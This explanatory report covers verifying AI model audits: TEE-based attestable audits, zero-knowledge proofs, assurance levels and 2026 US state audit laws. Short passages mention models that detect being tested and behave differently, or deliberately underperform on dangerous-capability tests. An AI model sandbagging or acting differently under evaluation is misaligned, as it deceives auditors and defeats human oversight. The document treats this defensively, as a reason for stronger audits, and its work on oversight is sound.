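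In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but nobody could list them all because no software linked the dataset to those models. Cesarano and Monperrus want companies to exchange signed statements about what each model was built from, without revealing trade secrets. They expect this to require pressure from regulators or contracts, because a company that discloses its training data may be giving evidence against itself.

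## How can an auditor test a secret model and tie the result to the one in use?

The provider in the email case might also say that an independent auditor tested its model in February and found it safe. The client's lawyer can rely on this only if the auditor tested the real model with questions the provider hadn't seen. But the provider won't hand over the weights, because anyone who has them can run or copy the model. The auditor also keeps the tests secret, because if the provider trained the model on them, a high score would show only that the model had learned the answers.

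Testing a model over the internet keeps its weights secret but reveals the tests to the provider, whose servers receive every question. The auditor also can't be sure which model answered, because a provider that recognises the auditor's requests can send them to a different model.

Even a perfect test in February covers only the model as it was then. By 6 March, the provider may have fine-tuned the model, quantized it or swapped it for a cheaper one, so the lawyer also needs a way to verify that the model that wrote the summary is the one the auditor tested.

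### An audit inside a TEE

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose using trusted execution environments (TEEs) for both problems. Neither party shows its secrets to the other. Both send them, encrypted, to a TEE running software that anyone can inspect. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test program and the questions, and the procedure then has three steps:

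1. Preparation, which is optional. Some TEEs have too little memory for a large model, so a TEE can make a smaller, quantized copy. The provider checks the TEE's attestation, then uploads the encrypted weights. The TEE quantizes the model, returns the encrypted copy, and publishes a signed statement with the hashes of both versions.
2. The audit. The provider uploads the encrypted model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor uploads the encrypted tests. The TEE runs them in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test program can interfere with the rest of the software. It publishes a single overall score in a public log, with a signed statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the tests.
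3. Use. The TEE that serves customers downloads these statements and shuts down if the provider's model has the wrong hash. The customer checks the attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the score.

If the provider had served the firm this way, the lawyer could check that the model that produced the 6 March summary was the one that received the February score. A customer who received a harmful answer could also take the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

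The paper's pseudocode omits the score from the data that the TEE signs in the second step, although according to the text the signature covers the score. This is probably a mistake, but anyone who copied the pseudocode would publish a score that nobody could verify.

Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals:

| Goal | How the design tries to meet it |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation includes hashes of the weights and the code |
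| Audit verifiability | The signed result includes a hash of the approved tests |
| Confidentiality | Weights and tests leave their owners only in encrypted form |
| Transparency | Anyone can rebuild the TEE's software and compare it with the published hash |
| Statelessness | Each customer session starts in a fresh TEE with empty memory |
| Output verifiability | The TEE signs every answer |

Statelessness prevents one customer's prompts from leaking to the next. It would also rule out an assistant that remembers earlier conversations, unless the customer resends them each time.

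The threat model has two adversaries. One can read, alter and forge messages on the network, though the design doesn't protect against anyone blocking the service altogether. The other has physical access or administrator rights, and can copy the machine's memory or return it to an earlier state. The design relies on encrypted memory to defeat the second adversary, but the attacks on Intel and AMD chips described earlier show that encryption may not be enough.

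Everyone also has to trust the maker of the TEE, which in the prototype is Amazon. The provider and the auditor could repeat the audit on TEEs from several makers, so that readers could choose which result to believe. But each additional TEE is another place where the secrets could leak. The design also doesn't prevent customers from working out parts of the model from its answers.

### What the prototype measured

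The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model quantized to 4 bits, in one of Amazon's Nitro enclaves, without a graphics processor. The researchers used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, XSum asks for short summaries, and ToxicChat contains messages that real users sent to chatbots. They ran the same model on ordinary machines, and an unquantized version on a graphics processor:

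| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | \$5.80 | \$2.61 | \$3.01 | \$0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

By the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, their method costs about 48 times as much in the enclave as on a graphics processor. The ratio they report, 21.7, is for the ordinary four-core machine. In the enclave, a 200-token summary would take nearly two minutes instead of one second. Most of the difference comes from not using a graphics processor. The researchers expect a TEE with a graphics processor to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected processing, but they haven't built one.

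I would worry more about the quantized copy, which is where the design asks for the most trust.

The preparation step is meant to let a provider deploy the full model and present the audit of the smaller copy as a valid approximation. The signed hashes show that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. The paper gives both 58.9% and 54.6% as the unquantized model's MMLU accuracy, apparently because of different ways of counting unreadable replies, so the loss from quantization may be anywhere from about three to seven percentage points. The toxicity rates of 2.4% and 2.6% are 12 and 13 answers out of 500, far too few to detect a small difference in safety.

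### Proofs and visits

A provider could instead run the tests itself and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. This hides the weights without a trusted chip. However, the provider has to read the questions to run the model on them, so the questions don't stay secret. The auditor can address this by having the provider commit to the weights before seeing the questions, and by using each question only once. But writing new questions for every audit costs money and makes scores harder to compare.

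Schnabl and colleagues describe proofs as orders of magnitude slower, citing a 2024 system by Tobin South and others, but newer systems have narrowed the gap. FlashProve's default setting, which proves only the model's choice of the next token, suits multiple-choice tests, where the answer is one letter. At its reported speed, 500 questions of up to 1,024 tokens each would take under an hour and a half on one graphics processor. But a test in which an agent works for hours can fill far more than the 16,384 tokens that Sable handles at once.

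The low-tech alternative is for the auditor to bring the tests to the provider's office, watch an engineer load the weights onto a machine with no network connection, run the tests, and wipe the machine afterwards. The auditor could also put a hash of the weights in the report. The hash would help the lawyer only if the provider later gave evidence of which weights it was serving.

| | TEE | Cryptographic proof | Supervised visit |
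|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor sees the weights | No | No, if the proof is zero-knowledge | Not necessarily |
| Provider sees the tests | No | Yes | Only if its machine keeps a copy |
| Outsiders have to trust | The chip's maker and whoever can open the server | The proof system and its code | The auditor |
| Suitable tests | Any program that fits in the TEE | Short tests of a whole-number model | Almost anything, including interviews |

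### What a valid attestation leaves open

An attested score can be correct without measuring the risk that matters. Only 1.78% of the messages in ToxicChat, or about nine in a sample of 500, are attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. The toxicity rate is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to determined attackers, and no evidence of whether an agent would obey an instruction hidden in a contract.

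The secrecy also makes a score harder to interpret. In the prototype, leaving out the replies that the test program couldn't read raises MMLU accuracy from 51.4% to 57.4%. An auditor who received only the overall score wouldn't know whether the model lacked knowledge or had ignored the instruction to answer with a single letter.

A matching hash shows that the weights are the same, but a model with the same weights can behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Some models can deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Auditors who suspect this will want to examine the model's internal activations, but in a TEE they can do so only if they wrote that examination into the test program beforehand.

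The system around the model can change too. Suppose that in February the provider's service filtered suspicious instructions out of documents, and the provider switched the filter off on 1 March to save money. The weights and their hash would stay the same, and the February score would still appear beside every answer. To prevent this, the auditor would have to test the whole service, and the attestation would have to cover the filter, the system prompt and the tools as well as the weights.

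### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should examine the company as well as the model. They want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can still miss |
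|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model over the internet, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years | All models, training data and computing records, with authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring or hardware, and collusion |
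| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company's infrastructure, attested hardware, short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost \$300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit \$1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

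Matching the audited model to the deployed one starts at AAL-2. The auditors build a statistical signature of the model's behaviour, using methods much like the black-box tests described earlier, and compare it with the behaviour of the public service. This might miss a small change, but it doesn't require the provider to move its whole service into TEEs.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and they want the conclusion to lapse automatically when any of those conditions changes. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and software would watch for smaller changes in between. The software has to distinguish changes that affect safety from the many that don't, and a company that knows what is monitored could make changes in places the software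 doesn't check.

The paper therefore calls for research and early trials to make the two highest levels possible. At AAL-4, specialists would attack the verification tools themselves, and auditors would take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Several independent teams would repeat the checks, and insiders could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. The paper also calls for research into a standard way to combine this evidence into one judgement about a company.

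Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment begins soon. These dates look optimistic because proof of training, one of their examples of evidence for AAL-3, still takes too much computation for large language models. AAL-4 also relies on hardware attestation, which a company that owns its servers may be able to forge.

### Access or cryptography

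A regulator with a small budget might do better to demand access to the company than attestations about its models. Much of the risk comes from things no benchmark score measures, such as how a company uses its models internally. An auditor could learn from incident records and interviews how OpenAI's staff handled the early alarm in the Hugging Face case, but not from a signed test result.

But access alone leaves the auditor dependent on what the company chooses to show. Brundage and colleagues concede that when the stakes are very high, someone who expects a company to exploit every opportunity to deceive wouldn't rely even on AAL-3. They have in mind cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's records. Attestation can also help people who have no access to the company, such as the client's lawyer, who can't interview the provider's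 engineers but could check a signature.

For most companies today, auditor access seems the better place to start, because it needs no new technology and catches carelessness as well as fraud. Attested results become more valuable as companies have more reason to deceive, provided someone other than the company controls physical access to the machines.

### What the audit laws of 2026 require

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to companies with annual revenue above \$500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028, each of these companies must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance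 with the law's main requirements, which include publishing and following a safety framework.

The company must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The lead auditor must sign a report that describes the method, the kind of information reviewed, the company's internal controls and any material departures from the rules. The law doesn't require an attestation, a hash of the model, or a check that the audited model is the one customers use. The company also sets its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures.

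The evidence may be hard to re-examine later. To protect its secrets, the company may insist that the auditor read documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. It must publish the report within 30 days but may redact it. It must keep an unredacted copy while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, but the company under audit holds that copy.

California's law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates auditors but doesn't require any company to commission an audit. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't assess their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. They also can't take a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft extended that ban for a year afterwards.

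The state can partly check auditors by investigating reports of misconduct and striking an auditor off the register, but registration isn't an endorsement. Brundage and colleagues want stronger oversight, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

California also enacted a law on independent verification organizations on the same day as AB 1405, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A California Senate press release describes it as a voluntary framework for assessing AI systems and models, so a provider that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

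AB 1405 has stricter evidence requirements than the Illinois law. Auditors must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, which could be difficult if a company doesn't let them take copies. Their reports must also list any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. This would presumably include never having confirmed that the tested model was the one in service.
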